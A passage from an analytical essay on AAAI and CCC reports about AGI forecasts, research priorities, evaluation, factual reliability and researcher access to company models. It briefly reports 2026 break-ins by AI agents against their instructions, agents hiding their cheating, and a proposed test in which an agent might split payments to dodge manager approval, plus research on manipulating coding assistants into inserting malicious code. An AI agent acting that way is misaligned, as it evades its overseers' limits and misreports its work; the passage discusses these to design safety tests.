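Other answers in the survey go a little further than the 76%. RTInsights reports that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. 61.8% thought a system would need to be at least half symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic, as a program for checking tax returns might. These answers count against neural networks on their own, but adding symbolic techniques could be what makes current methods work. It's also unclear what "half" would measure, since a small symbolic program that checks every answer might use a thousandth of a system's computing power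 and still determine which answers the system can give.

The panel left the second claim open, since AAAI's chapter on reasoning lists as an unanswered question whether AGI-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods. Mackworth's chapter contradicts the fourth claim, since it reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents with human-level abilities or better.

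### How much chance "unlikely" leaves

Some readers of the report argue that a respondent who chose "unlikely" over "very unlikely" must see a real chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. A 10% chance of something so important would justify substantial preparation. Other readers reply that people attach very different numbers to these words. A respondent could choose "unlikely" out of professional caution while privately thinking the chance is close to zero.

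An invented split of the responses can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose 50% of respondents chose "unlikely", 26% chose "very unlikely", and the other 24% gave scaling an average 60% chance of success. If "unlikely" means 20% and "very unlikely" means 3%, the overall average is about 25%. If they mean 5% and 0.5%, it is about 17%, and most of that comes from the 24% who did not call success unlikely. Whether to give weight to that minority's view therefore matters more than what "unlikely" means.

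Asking for numbers would have removed this ambiguity but not the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys that did ask AI researchers for probabilities and dates. In 2022 the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, a term close to AGI, by 2060. In a similar survey in 2023 the date was 2047, thirteen years sooner. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The review also found that different framings of a question produced substantially different answers, and it points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

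Experts can disagree just as widely about systems that already exist. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its coauthors estimated the probability that an AI agent would write a research paper good enough for a favourable review. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. All twelve had full details of the software around the agent, and they were estimating what AI could do in June 2026.

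### The chapter on hype

The chapter on perception and reality, which Rodney Brooks chaired, gives a reason to distrust optimistic forecasts. AI has gone through several cycles of excitement and "winter" since 1956, and AAAI compares this history with the Gartner Hype Cycle, a consultancy's curve in which expectations for a technology rise to a peak, collapse and slowly recover. In November 2024 Gartner judged that generative AI had just passed the peak of expectations.

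The curve describes expectations, so it is a weak guide to what the technology will do. Expectations can fall because a product has stopped improving, or because people have become used to one that is still improving quickly.

Brooks's chapter is more convincing about how exaggeration spreads. It borrows a comparison from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*. If English had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, lorries and nuclear submarines, almost anything people said about vehicles would be false of most of them. "AI" now covers a similar range, so people can easily take a claim that is true of one kind of system and wrongly apply it to all of them. The chapter also describes social scientists who planned for the retraining of lorry drivers because of forecasts about self-driving lorries, but the lorries did not appear on schedule.

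The claim that hype distorts research rests on weaker evidence. Of those who answered, 90% said the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research: 74% said hype drives the direction of research, 12% said theoretical work suffers, and 4% said fewer students are interested in academic research. But the question was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", which presupposes that a mismatch exists and does harm. A respondent who thought excitement had brought useful money into the field had to reject that premise.

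The 79% who denied that perception matches reality had a similar complaint, and a separate survey offers some support for it. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in 2024 what one thing most worried them about AI, 5.1% of the answers concerned hype, compared with 4.5% for bias and 3% for existential risk.

In Brooks's chapter, 78% of those who answered a survey question on what the profession could do wanted a project to counter hype by checking claims about AI. Such a project would catch exaggeration but miss the opposite mistake, when experts tell the public that a capability is decades away and it arrives the next year. A public repository of predictions would reveal both kinds of error, but it drew some of the weakest support in the survey.

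### The record since early 2025

The AI100 group's remark that few people had predicted the AI of 2026 suggests that experts have also underestimated progress. According to Science News, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had answered more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, although OpenAI had funded the test's development and had access to its questions while building o3. The most advanced agents at the time still struggled to order a pizza online.

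Here is how some of the judgements of early 2025 look in December 2026.

| Judgement in early 2025 | Record since | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has levelled off | Large gains in mathematics and software | Overtaken |
| AI struggles with long-term planning | Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Overtaken for software |
| Language models' reasoning has no guarantee of correctness | Models write proofs that a computer can check | Overtaken where a checker exists |
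| Nobody will solve factual errors soon | Best models without tools still below 60% on one test in April 2026 | Holds for models without tools |
| AI lacks continual learning and episodic memory | Proofs and benchmark scores do not measure these | Largely untested |
| Scaling alone will not produce AGI | Developers combined scaling with other methods | Untested |

Stuart Russell stated the first judgement most clearly when he told New Scientist that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued", according to TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*. Live Science reported that some respondents held a similar view, citing flat benchmark scores and the fact that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, and *A Definition of AGI* scores it at 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4, on a scale where 100% matches a well-educated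 adult.

If Russell's phrase "in the conventional sense" refers only to training larger models on more text, Russell may have been right about the plateau, because much of the later progress came from other sources. But readers who took the remark to mean that AI was about to stall were badly misled.

Russell also told Live Science that the feedforward circuits at the core of language models have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that their representations have gaps. These circuits pass information in one direction through a fixed number of layers. In Go, for example, a chain of stones survives only if at least one of its stones has an empty point beside it. A short program can check a chain of any length by following it from stone to stone, but a fixed circuit needs enough layers for the longest chain, and an unusual position can fool it. Russell's evidence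 was that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs.

Reasoning models avoid part of this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, so the same circuit runs many times on one problem. Any step can still be wrong, so a long chain of reasoning is more reliable when a separate program rejects the bad steps. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this by verifying every line of a proof.

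That arrangement is close to one Francesca Rossi suggested in the interview with IBM, in which a language model might produce an answer and a symbolic component could check its logic. Supporters of symbolic AI can therefore count Lean as a success, while their opponents can answer that the neural network did the creative part and Lean only checked the work. Both descriptions are accurate, which makes the survey's question about how symbolic a system must be even harder to score.

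Rossi also complained that models could solve Olympiad problems and still fail at sums a schoolchild could do. That complaint was about inconsistency, so success on harder problems does not answer it. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (2026), a blog post that draws on the AAAI report, gives some evidence that the problem persists. In April 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored below 60% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without tools or extended thinking. These scores do not show how the models perform with document retrieval and fact-checking tools, which AAAI's chapter on factuality lists among the main remedies for factual errors.

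*A Definition of AGI* divides intelligence into ten domains and finds critical deficits in long-term memory storage, the largest gap in AI systems' abilities. If the domains count equally, a system that was perfect at nine of them but could store no new memories would score 90%, yet it would be unable to learn a new job the way a junior office worker does.

Whether events support the 76% who doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI depends on what they meant by "scaling". Marcus (2025), an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of scaling, described it a month before the AAAI report as reaching AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs", the chips that train models. By that definition, events have not contradicted the majority, because the leading companies also added training in step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools. But these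 methods were not new. AAAI's chapter on reasoning already discussed "large reasoning models" in March 2025, so respondents could fairly have counted these methods among "current AI approaches". By this broader definition, the systems of late 2026 are largely scaled-up versions of those that existed at the time of the survey, and the majority's doubt looks much weaker than it did.

It has not yet been proved wrong under either meaning, because the field has not agreed that any system is AGI. Company leaders' forecasts also remain open, and some leaders have kept to their dates. In early 2025 Hassabis forecast AGI in three to five years, or 2028–2030. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that he expected it in two to three years, which falls in the same period. His expected date has therefore not moved back, despite the common joke that AGI is always the same number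 of years away.

### Whether the panel changed its mind

Members of the 2025 panel have discussed both chapters in public since the report came out, but they did so too early to respond to most of this. AAAI's video discussion of AGI went online on 12 December 2025, with Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University as speakers and Rossi as moderator. It was probably recorded earlier, because UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) advertised an AAAI webinar with the same four people for 16 June, three months after the report.

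A second video, on perception and reality, followed on 2 January 2026. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists the speakers as Brooks, Thomas Dietterich, Peter Stone and Gary Marcus, who had not been on the panel. Marcus and Brooks were well known for challenging large claims about AI, and none of the four appeared on behalf of a company that builds the largest models. Both videos were online by 2 January, so they can't include the panel members' views on AI's progress during the rest of 2026.

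## The research the bodies ask for

Research funders have to choose projects before anyone knows which forecast of AGI is right. Four documents connected with AAAI or the CCC, dating from 2015 to 2025, offer advice on what to choose. Much of it is about how to tell whether an AI system will do what people intend, which matters whether AGI is near or distant.

### Verification, validity, security and control

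*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides the technical work of making AI reliable into verification, validity, security and control. AAAI's *AI Magazine* had published the article in 2015, but it is not an AAAI position. The three wrote in their own names, with input from attendees of a conference on the future of AI. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the article. Tegmark was also president of the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter.

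Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. Engineers have done this for seL4, the core program of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against a specification. The proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

Validity concerns whether the requirement was the right one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again, so its owner should have asked for a clean floor instead.

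Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system. Better-designed hardware and software could prevent flaws like Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private data from web servers. Control means people can still intervene after a system has started work. A self-driving car that hands the steering back to its driver has to do so early enough for the driver to take over safely.

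A verification proof shows only that a system will meet its requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. A proof about a self-driving car might assume that the cameras can see the lane markings. If snow covered the markings, the assumption would be false, but the proof would still be valid. The vacuum cleaner could also pass verification, because it meets its requirement to clean up as much dirt as possible. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the requirement itself in the same way, because there is no separate formal definition of what is desirable.

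Systems that learn are harder to verify. Statistical theory offers some guarantees about them, but even in simplified settings those guarantees require prohibitively large amounts of data. Systems that rewrite themselves raise a further problem. Because of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system can't, in the obvious way, prove that another system like it is accurate.

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents show why the distinction between verification and validity is useful. The agents' instructions forbade the break-ins, so the agents failed to meet a sound requirement. But if training rewarded them for finishing tasks by any means, the developers also set the wrong requirement, which better instructions would not fix.

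Russell and colleagues extend the four headings to much more capable systems. They want research on "containers" that could confine an unsafe system, and on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist attempts to change them or switch them off. They also include work outside computer science, such as forecasting which jobs AI will automate and deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. They caution that the list is not exhaustive.

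### A twenty-year plan

A much larger group worked on *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019). According to the roadmap, the CCC approached AAAI's leaders about a long-term plan, and 91 researchers took part in three workshops between November 2018 and January 2019. More than 500 people attended a meeting about a preliminary version. Yolanda Gil was then AAAI's president and Bart Selman its president-elect. AAAI co-sponsored the work, although a disclaimer attributes the opinions to the authors.

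The roadmap has three priority areas. Integrated intelligence means combining separate abilities, so that a system that reads medical records can also plan treatment. Meaningful interaction covers how AI systems work with people, including how they explain themselves and accept correction. Self-aware learning would produce systems that recognise the limits of what they have learned.

Those limits matter in hospitals. A system trained on patients at a university hospital may do badly at a veterans' hospital, where the patients are different, or on a disease that was missing from its training data. Gil and Selman describe several possible defences. Designers could build in a margin of safety, as engineers do for bridges. The system could monitor incoming data for signs that its assumptions no longer hold, or estimate its own uncertainty so that a doctor knows when to ignore its output.

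Unlike Russell and colleagues, Gil and Selman set dates. The table gives a selection of their goals, counting the milestones from 2019.

| Subject | By 2024 | By 2029 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Methods that learn accurate, explainable models from data with meaningful features | Explainable or interpretable models required for all high-risk uses | Every AI system can explain its beliefs and reasoning |
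| Uncertainty | Estimates that cover basic changes in the data | Detection of most forms of flawed data | Every AI system has a model of its own competence |
| User control | Users can correct undesirable behaviour | Systems convey uncertainty and let users intervene | Users can rely on this in high-risk situations |

Dates make a plan easier to check, but some of these goals are too vague to score. By 2024 a user could tell a chatbot that it was wrong and often get a better answer. The milestone for user control doesn't specify how often such corrections have to work, so it is unclear whether this meets it.

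Gil and Selman also expected that even after twenty years AI systems would be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". Progress in mathematics and software has been much faster than this suggests, which affects the rest of the schedule. The 2029 target for explainable models in high-risk uses looked ambitious for the AI that the workshop participants had in mind, but in 2026 companies were already giving far more capable agents access to real computer systems.

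### Six possible successors to current AI

CCC returned to the subject in 2025 with a different question: what might replace deep neural networks and the large models built from them? The nine authors drew on their roundtables with AAAI Fellows and other researchers, and looked for research directions that met four criteria. Each had to be distinct enough to exclude some projects, and possible but not necessarily likely. It also had to include a means of reaching its goal and respond to a specific technical issue. They chose six:

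- Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with logic and explicit knowledge, for instance to reject a language model's answer when it contradicts known facts.
- Neuromorphic AI runs on hardware that imitates neurons, which could save power in small mobile devices.
- Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world, although skills that a robot learns in simulation may not work outside it.
- Multi-agent AI divides a job among specialised agents, such as a planner, a coder and a critic.
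- Human-centred AI would have social understanding built in from the start, so that it could work with people instead of replacing them.
- Quantum AI would use quantum computers for search, optimisation and physical simulation. CCC calls it "still somewhat speculative", partly because moving data into and out of a quantum device can cost more than the device saves.

CCC considers a change of paradigm "virtually inevitable" because earlier approaches, such as symbolic AI and statistical machine learning, were each replaced. Those are few cases to generalise from. The current paradigm has also lasted partly because researchers have added methods from other approaches to it. CCC itself notes that many techniques for making neural networks more efficient came from earlier kinds of AI. Developers now build teams of agents out of language models, so multi-agent research has partly merged with the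 approach it might have replaced.

Safety is not one of the six directions. The criteria probably explain this, since safety is a goal rather than a method, and researchers could pursue it in any of the six. But a funder who relied only on the list could support all six without funding any safety tests.

### A science of evaluation

AAAI's 2025 report has a chapter on evaluation, chaired by Karen Myers of the research institute SRI International. It says that organisations are already deploying AI systems without good ways of assessing them. In AAAI's survey, 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation "is impeding AI research progress", and 8% disagreed. Asked for the biggest challenge in evaluating AI, 40% chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18% the cost or time.

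The statement that 75% of respondents agreed with was about research rather than safety. Someone could agree with it because weak tests make it hard to tell which of two algorithms is better. Myers's chapter also infers a concern that companies are rushing AI into use, because only 58% thought organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI without better evaluation. But respondents were predicting what organisations would do, and the survey did not ask whether they approved of it.

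Most current evaluation relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. They have been very useful. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of the field, attributes AI's most dramatic progress largely to narrow tests that outside bodies such as funders imposed on researchers. A benchmark score gives quick, clear feedback, but only on the one or two qualities it measures.

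Suppose two medical systems each answer 950 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. On the other 50, one responds that it is unsure, while the other confidently recommends dangerous doses. Their scores are identical, but a hospital could perhaps use the first and should reject the second.

A better scoring rule would separate those two systems, but it would not show how either performs on a hospital ward. Nurses may phrase questions differently from the people who wrote the benchmark. Tired doctors may accept bad advice they would have noticed in a laboratory, which is why Myers's chapter calls for evaluating whether people and AI do better together. Criminals may look for an unusual question that makes the system reveal patient records. A system that keeps learning can also change after it has passed the test.

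A benchmark score may be misleading if the questions were in the training data, or if developers have worked to raise the score and neglected everything else. A benchmark of dangerous situations would help, but only with the dangers its designers thought of. A good score is therefore not enough to show that a system is safe to deploy, though a poor one can be a good reason not to deploy it.

The chapter's proposed "science of evaluation" would include ways to monitor systems over long periods, study how people use them, and weigh one quality against another, such as transparency against cost. The Santa Fe Institute's *Measuring AI in the World* describes a meeting of practitioners, scientists and theorists to lay the foundations of such a science for generative AI. Gil and Selman had earlier complained that competitions with scoreboards tend to involve narrow, unconnected problems. They preferred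 the model of RoboCup, a robot football competition whose participants make the rules harder as the robots improve.

### Guarantees for reasoning

AAAI's chapter on reasoning distinguishes sound reasoning, whose conclusions must be true if the premises are, from plausible reasoning, which is often right but carries no guarantee. For example, a university could use either to schedule its exams. Given enough time, a SAT solver, which reasons soundly about yes-or-no conditions, will find a timetable that meets every condition or prove that none exists. A language model may quickly produce a timetable that looks fine but gives one student two exams at the same time.

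The chapter's chairs want to restore guarantees to systems based on language models, especially those that act alone where mistakes are dangerous. One way is to use a method that cannot produce a wrong answer, and another is to check each answer afterwards. Checking works well for the timetable, since a short program can look for clashes, and it works for mathematical proofs. It is much harder for medical advice, because nobody has a program that can detect every bad recommendation. The validity problem also remains, since even a guaranteed timetable is useless if someone left a building closure out of the solver's input.

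In the survey, only 37.4% of those who answered thought a process needed guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning. The chairs suggest that the field may need to explain the value of formal methods better, but that is too much to infer from a question about definitions. People can believe that a detective reasons without guarantees and still want guarantees for the software in a nuclear power station. The survey also found that 71.7% rated explainability and verifiability as very important.

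Two of the chairs, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, discussed guarantees again, as well as reasons not to imitate human reasoning, in a video that Smith described in January 2026. Those reasons need not conflict with the view of the 47% of respondents who called a focus on human-level reasoning essential, because a system can reach a human level by other means. Chess programs did so by considering far more moves than people can.

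### Factual reliability

AAAI's chapter on factuality, chaired by Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, calls a system factual if it "refrains from outputting false statements". This is difficult for language models because they rebuild information from scattered traces of their training rather than looking it up in a fixed store. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and writes an answer from them. The results depend on the quality of the documents, so a system that searches the whole web may repeat a satirical story as news. Developers can also check answers against a set of rules, for example to stop an airline's chatbot from promising a refund larger than the fare.

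The chapter's main evidence that the problem remained unsolved was the SimpleQA test. In December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of its questions correctly. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 68.8%, on the company's broader FACTS tests, which also cover web search and images. The scores below 60% from April 2026 came from models without tools or extended thinking, so they don't show that progress had reversed.

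According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the people who compiled the test questions chose ones that were difficult for GPT-4, and later partly filtered them to be difficult for three newer models. A score of 72% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 28% of ordinary questions wrong. The selection also makes the models used to select the questions look worse beside later ones, because the questions target their weaknesses.

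Factuality, as the chapter defines it, also differs slightly from accuracy. If one model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly and 28 incorrectly, while another answers 50 correctly, 2 incorrectly and declines the other 48, the first is more accurate but makes fourteen times as many false statements. A model that never answered would be perfectly factual but useless, so a sensible target has to combine factuality and accuracy.

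About 60% of respondents doubted that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. Trustworthiness is broader, and includes whether people can understand a system, whether it works in unusual conditions, and whether it acts in line with human values. Of the respondents, 59% agreed that the current concept of trustworthiness is ill-defined, which makes it hard to know what solving it would mean. Some preferred to work on reducing risk instead of looking for a complete solution. Recent scores are consistent with the respondents' doubts so far, but are improving fast. Smith called false outputs from language models "AI's toughest problem" when introducing a July 2026 video discussion with Kautz and two other researchers.

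### Safety tests for agents

The AAAI report's clearest request for safety tests of agents is a single line in Myers's chapter, which calls for frameworks to evaluate agents "that can take actions in the world". One line looks like too little after the break-ins of 2026. The report also has a whole chapter on agents, chaired by Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, but it is mainly about combining language models with older research on how several agents cooperate and negotiate, and it mentions safety as something to ensure along the way.

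In one possible test, an agent pays a company's invoices, and payments above a certain size need a manager's approval. Testers give the agent a copy of the accounts system with no real money in it, then set a deadline that it can meet only by splitting a large payment into small ones. They check the payment records as well as the agent's own report, because some of the agents in 2026 hid their cheating. They repeat the test many times with different details, since an agent that breaks the rule once in 500 attempts will usually pass a short trial.

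Testing each agent separately is not enough when several work together. Suppose a shop has one agent that cuts prices when stock is high and another that orders more stock when sales rise. Each rule is sensible, but together they could fill the warehouse with goods that the shop sells at a loss, because each price cut raises sales and each rise in sales brings in more stock. The older research on coordination could help, but Dignum and Wooldridge write in their chapter that its influence on the new generation of agents is unclear.

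In the survey, 59.28% of respondents chose difficulty of interpretation as a challenge for systems of several agents based on language models, and 50.9% chose security risks. But 68.86% saw potential for solving problems collaboratively, so the answers support testing these systems more than abandoning them.

### Priorities or lists?

Russell and colleagues call their proposals "priorities", as do Gil and Selman. A priority should help a funder who can't afford everything by showing what to fund first, what it costs or what to give up.

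| Document | Ranks topics? | Gives costs? | Drops a topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | No, but separates short-term from long-term work | No | No |
| Gil and Selman | Partly, through three areas and dated goals | Yes, for research centres and laboratories | No |
| CCC | No | No | No |
| AAAI's four technical chapters | No, but the survey shows preferences among some methods | No | No |

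Gil and Selman come closest to a real plan. They put the cost of one national research centre at about $100 million a year for at least ten years, or $1 billion in total. That would support roughly 100 academics, 200 engineers and 500 students. But this is the price of an institution, not of a topic. Their suggested themes for a centre include both trustworthy AI and assistive robotics, and the price doesn't help a government choose between them. They also insist that the new money must not come from existing programmes, so nobody has to lose. (Who should pay, and who gets the computing power, is a separate argument.)

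The documents, understandably, mostly list research topics without ranking them. Researchers who volunteer for a workshop are unlikely to vote against their own subject, and a body that publicly dropped a topic would anger the members who work on it. AAAI did have some survey results it could have used for a ranking. Only 24% of respondents thought research on human-like personalities was important for making AI trustworthy, compared with 70% for research on models that can describe their own reasoning. A panel could have used these results to advise funders to spend less on research into human-like personalities.

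A funder can give one topic priority without cutting the others much. If $100 million were divided equally among the AAAI report's 17 topics, each would get about $5.9 million. Doubling the share for evaluation would leave the other 16 with about $5.5 million each, roughly 6% less.

### Breadth or safety first

CCC argues for breadth on the grounds that nobody can reliably pick the next successful approach. Public funders supported neural networks for decades as part of a varied portfolio, without knowing that they would succeed. David Danks, one of the CCC authors, had already called for more variety in 2023, telling the journalist Bennie Mols, "let a thousand AIs bloom".

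As a made-up example, if each of CCC's six directions had an independent 10% chance of producing a major advance, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would succeed. Putting all the money into one direction would do as well only if it raised that direction's chance from 10% to 47%. The advantage of spreading the money shrinks if the directions tend to fail together, for instance because they all lack trained researchers. The history is also selective, because neglected ideas that succeeded are easier to remember than the many that didn't.

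Russell and colleagues argue for safety research without assuming that danger is likely. People insure their homes although fires are rare, and in the same way a small but real chance of very powerful AI justifies a modest investment in making it safe. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer has to pay after a fire, whereas a research project may find nothing. The argument also supports only a modest investment, so the case for concentrating on safety needs a further reason. Their article suggests that companies will fund work on capability without any help when small improvements in performance are worth large sums. Public money could then do more good in safety, where the commercial reward is often weaker.

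The disagreement depends partly on how quickly people expect AI to advance. Gil and Selman note that speech recognition took four decades of research to mature. A funder who expects extremely capable AI within five years gains little from a new paradigm that arrives in twenty, but one who expects current methods to stall has good reason to look for alternatives now.

Concentrating on safety is also risky, because some methods may work only on today's systems. Tools for inspecting a language model's internal workings might be useless on neuromorphic hardware, whose results can vary between runs or machines. Tests of behaviour are less likely to have this problem. The invoice test, for example, would work on any agent that can use the accounts system, whether it runs on a neural network, logical rules or something not yet invented. Evaluation is therefore a sensible first choice for a funder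 who can't decide between breadth and safety.

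## Public funding, computing power and access to company models

Testing an AI agent requires access to it and enough money to run the test many times. Companies build nearly all the leading models, and few universities have the computing power to build comparable ones, so university teams usually depend on companies for access.

In the 2023 letter that AAAI published, its presidents asked governments to ensure that scientists have "sufficient resources to perform research on large-scale models". They also asked companies to develop ways of giving university researchers access to "corporate AI models, resources, and expertise".

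The two requests meet different needs. A researcher who wants to train twenty small models and see which of them learn to cheat needs computing power, which a free chatbot account doesn't provide. Looking inside a closed model requires access from the company, even for a researcher with a government grant for computing. The signatories did not specify how much money would be enough or how deep the access should go, so a government or company could claim to have met the requests by providing very little.

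### How large the gap is

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 to build its first transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2023, Google spent almost $200 million on computing for one model, Gemini Ultra. Stanford HAI estimated that companies had more than 1,000 times the computing power of universities.

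*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article for CCC, cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents reported no budget for cloud computing. A training run that takes a company 100 days on 10,000 GPUs would take a researcher about 685 years on four of the same chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that researchers can rent time on company supercomputers. A university therefore doesn't have to own the chips, but its researchers do need money to pay the rent.

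The gap in research spending between universities is also growing. Allen and Taufer report that spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. Professors at the richer departments may have more in common with company researchers than with professors at small state universities.

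AAAI's 2025 report has chapters on the role of academia and on geopolitics. In the introduction, Francesca Rossi links researchers' moves to companies with doubts about the purpose of academic AI research and about whether universities can keep students and recruit faculty. AAAI found that 95% of survey respondents were interested in multidisciplinary research. The presidents had asked governments to support such research in 2023. Some of it, such as studying how nurses respond to a system's advice, depends more on a hospital's cooperation than on large amounts of computing power.

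Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell are less certain than the presidents that more funding is the solution. In their chapter, they ask whether academics need much larger computing budgets or whether scale matters only temporarily. If smaller models soon match today's largest ones, a government that buys a huge computer now could regret it. But even then, companies might keep their best models closed, so the request for access would still matter.

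### Do safety claims need outside tests?

The case for both requests depends on three premises: safety claims need independent testing, independent testers need access to company models, and companies won't provide enough access without being asked.

A company has advantages in testing its own model. Its staff know how they trained it, can examine early versions and can delay a release. They also have a commercial reason to prefer favourable results, which can distort the published record even if nobody lies. If a flawed model has an even chance of passing each of five safety tests, and the results are independent, there is a 97% chance that it will pass at least one. A company that published only its favourable results would almost always have one to publish. An outside team that chose one of the tests in advance would catch the flaw half the time.

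*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that research scientists do with a closed model is also increasingly difficult to verify when outsiders cannot see the model's training data, its design or how it fails. A biologist might publish a result that depends on a model's answers, and a second biologist who gets different answers may be unable to find out why.

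These are good reasons for independent tests, but weaker reasons for universities to run them, since a government laboratory or a paid auditor could be just as independent. Conitzer and Russell argue that academia has a natural role because it has no duty to shareholders, but academics have other incentives. A student who finds an alarming flaw in a famous model can probably publish it in a good journal, while one who runs the same test and finds nothing may struggle to publish at all. The best arrangement would probably include several kinds of tester with different incentives.

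### What kind of access a test needs

How much access an outsider needs depends on the claim.

| Claim a company might make | What an outsider needs to test it |
|---|---|
| The agent obeys spending limits | An account and enough credits for many attempts |
| The model refuses to help with weapons | An account, and permission to ask dangerous questions |
| The model has no concealed aim | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or another way to inspect its internal workings |
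| The test questions were not in the training data | The training data, or a means of searching it |
| A new training method makes models safer | Computing power to train models with and without the method |

Only the last of these requires training a model, and researchers might learn something useful by training small ones. The others mostly require permission. If an agent test costs $2 per attempt, 10,000 attempts cost $20,000, which is one ten-thousandth of what Google spent on computing for Gemini Ultra. The high cost of training is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how much money safety research needs.

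Some projects with public computing time show that academics can study AI without building a leading model. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette developed a method called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output looked normal. They found that the AI systems themselves were at risk of attack. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

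Researchers can examine a model's internals in this way only if they have its weights or the developer gives them access. Academics can study models whose weights have been published, but a closed model may have learned to behave differently, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a 2026 analysis of human rights in the European Union, rejects a general right to unlimited computing. Its test is whether universities have enough capacity to check claims, identify risks and develop alternatives without depending on the firms they are evaluating.

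### What companies offer

Companies offer some access without being legally required to. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes for academic or nonprofit researchers as they stood on 19 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them.

| Programme | Company | What researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher Access Program | OpenAI | Credits |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | OpenAI | Seats (user accounts) |
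| External Researcher Access Program | Anthropic | Credits |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Anthropic | Seats |
| AI for Science project credits | Anthropic | Credits |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | A mixture, including specialised access |

Anthropic's offer of 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups is generous, but at least three of the company's four programmes are for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields. A chemist who uses Claude to analyse a reaction may become a paying customer and recommend it to colleagues, while a researcher who looks for ways to make Claude misbehave less clearly helps sales. Companies will therefore probably be more generous with tools for science than with access for researchers who look for faults in their models, although a company that wants to find those faults early also has a reason to provide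 that access.

Lavinda expected to find many hidden institutional requirements for entry, but found only three across the ten programmes. Nine of the ten stated who was eligible, and five excluded some types of institution. The terms were vaguer about what happened after an award:

- Six programmes did not state how long access would last.
- Seven reported no measure of whether anyone used the access or achieved anything with it.
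- Between five and seven did not state who was liable for how the access was used.
- Eight or nine did not make clear that a researcher could start the intended work without further approval from a university.

These figures cover all ten programmes, including four that universities or public bodies ran. They come from two rounds of coding by language models, and the two rounds agreed rather poorly on the last point. The figures on duration and measures of use are therefore more reliable than the others.

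Lavinda also describes a personal experience at a US university. After receiving a 25-seat workspace, Lavinda asked the university's technology department to review the tool, which university policy required even though the tool was free. The request covered only public or unrestricted research information, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive answer. The company could count 25 seats as awarded although the team wasn't authorised to use them as planned. One case can't establish how common this is, but it illustrates why the number of awards is a poor measure of access.

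There is better evidence that companies are sharing less of their research. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) reported drastic cuts to Meta's fundamental research unit and said that DeepMind no longer published technical details of its leading work. A company could publish less and still give researchers access to its models. However, researchers who have an account but no technical details can observe what a model does and will often be unable to explain it.

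It is plausible that companies won't share enough for serious safety testing unless someone forces them to, especially when it comes to weights and training data, but the claim that they will share nothing is too strong. To check the first claim, we would need to know how many safety researchers applied for access and how many the companies refused. The programmes' public terms don't show this.

### Paying your own critics

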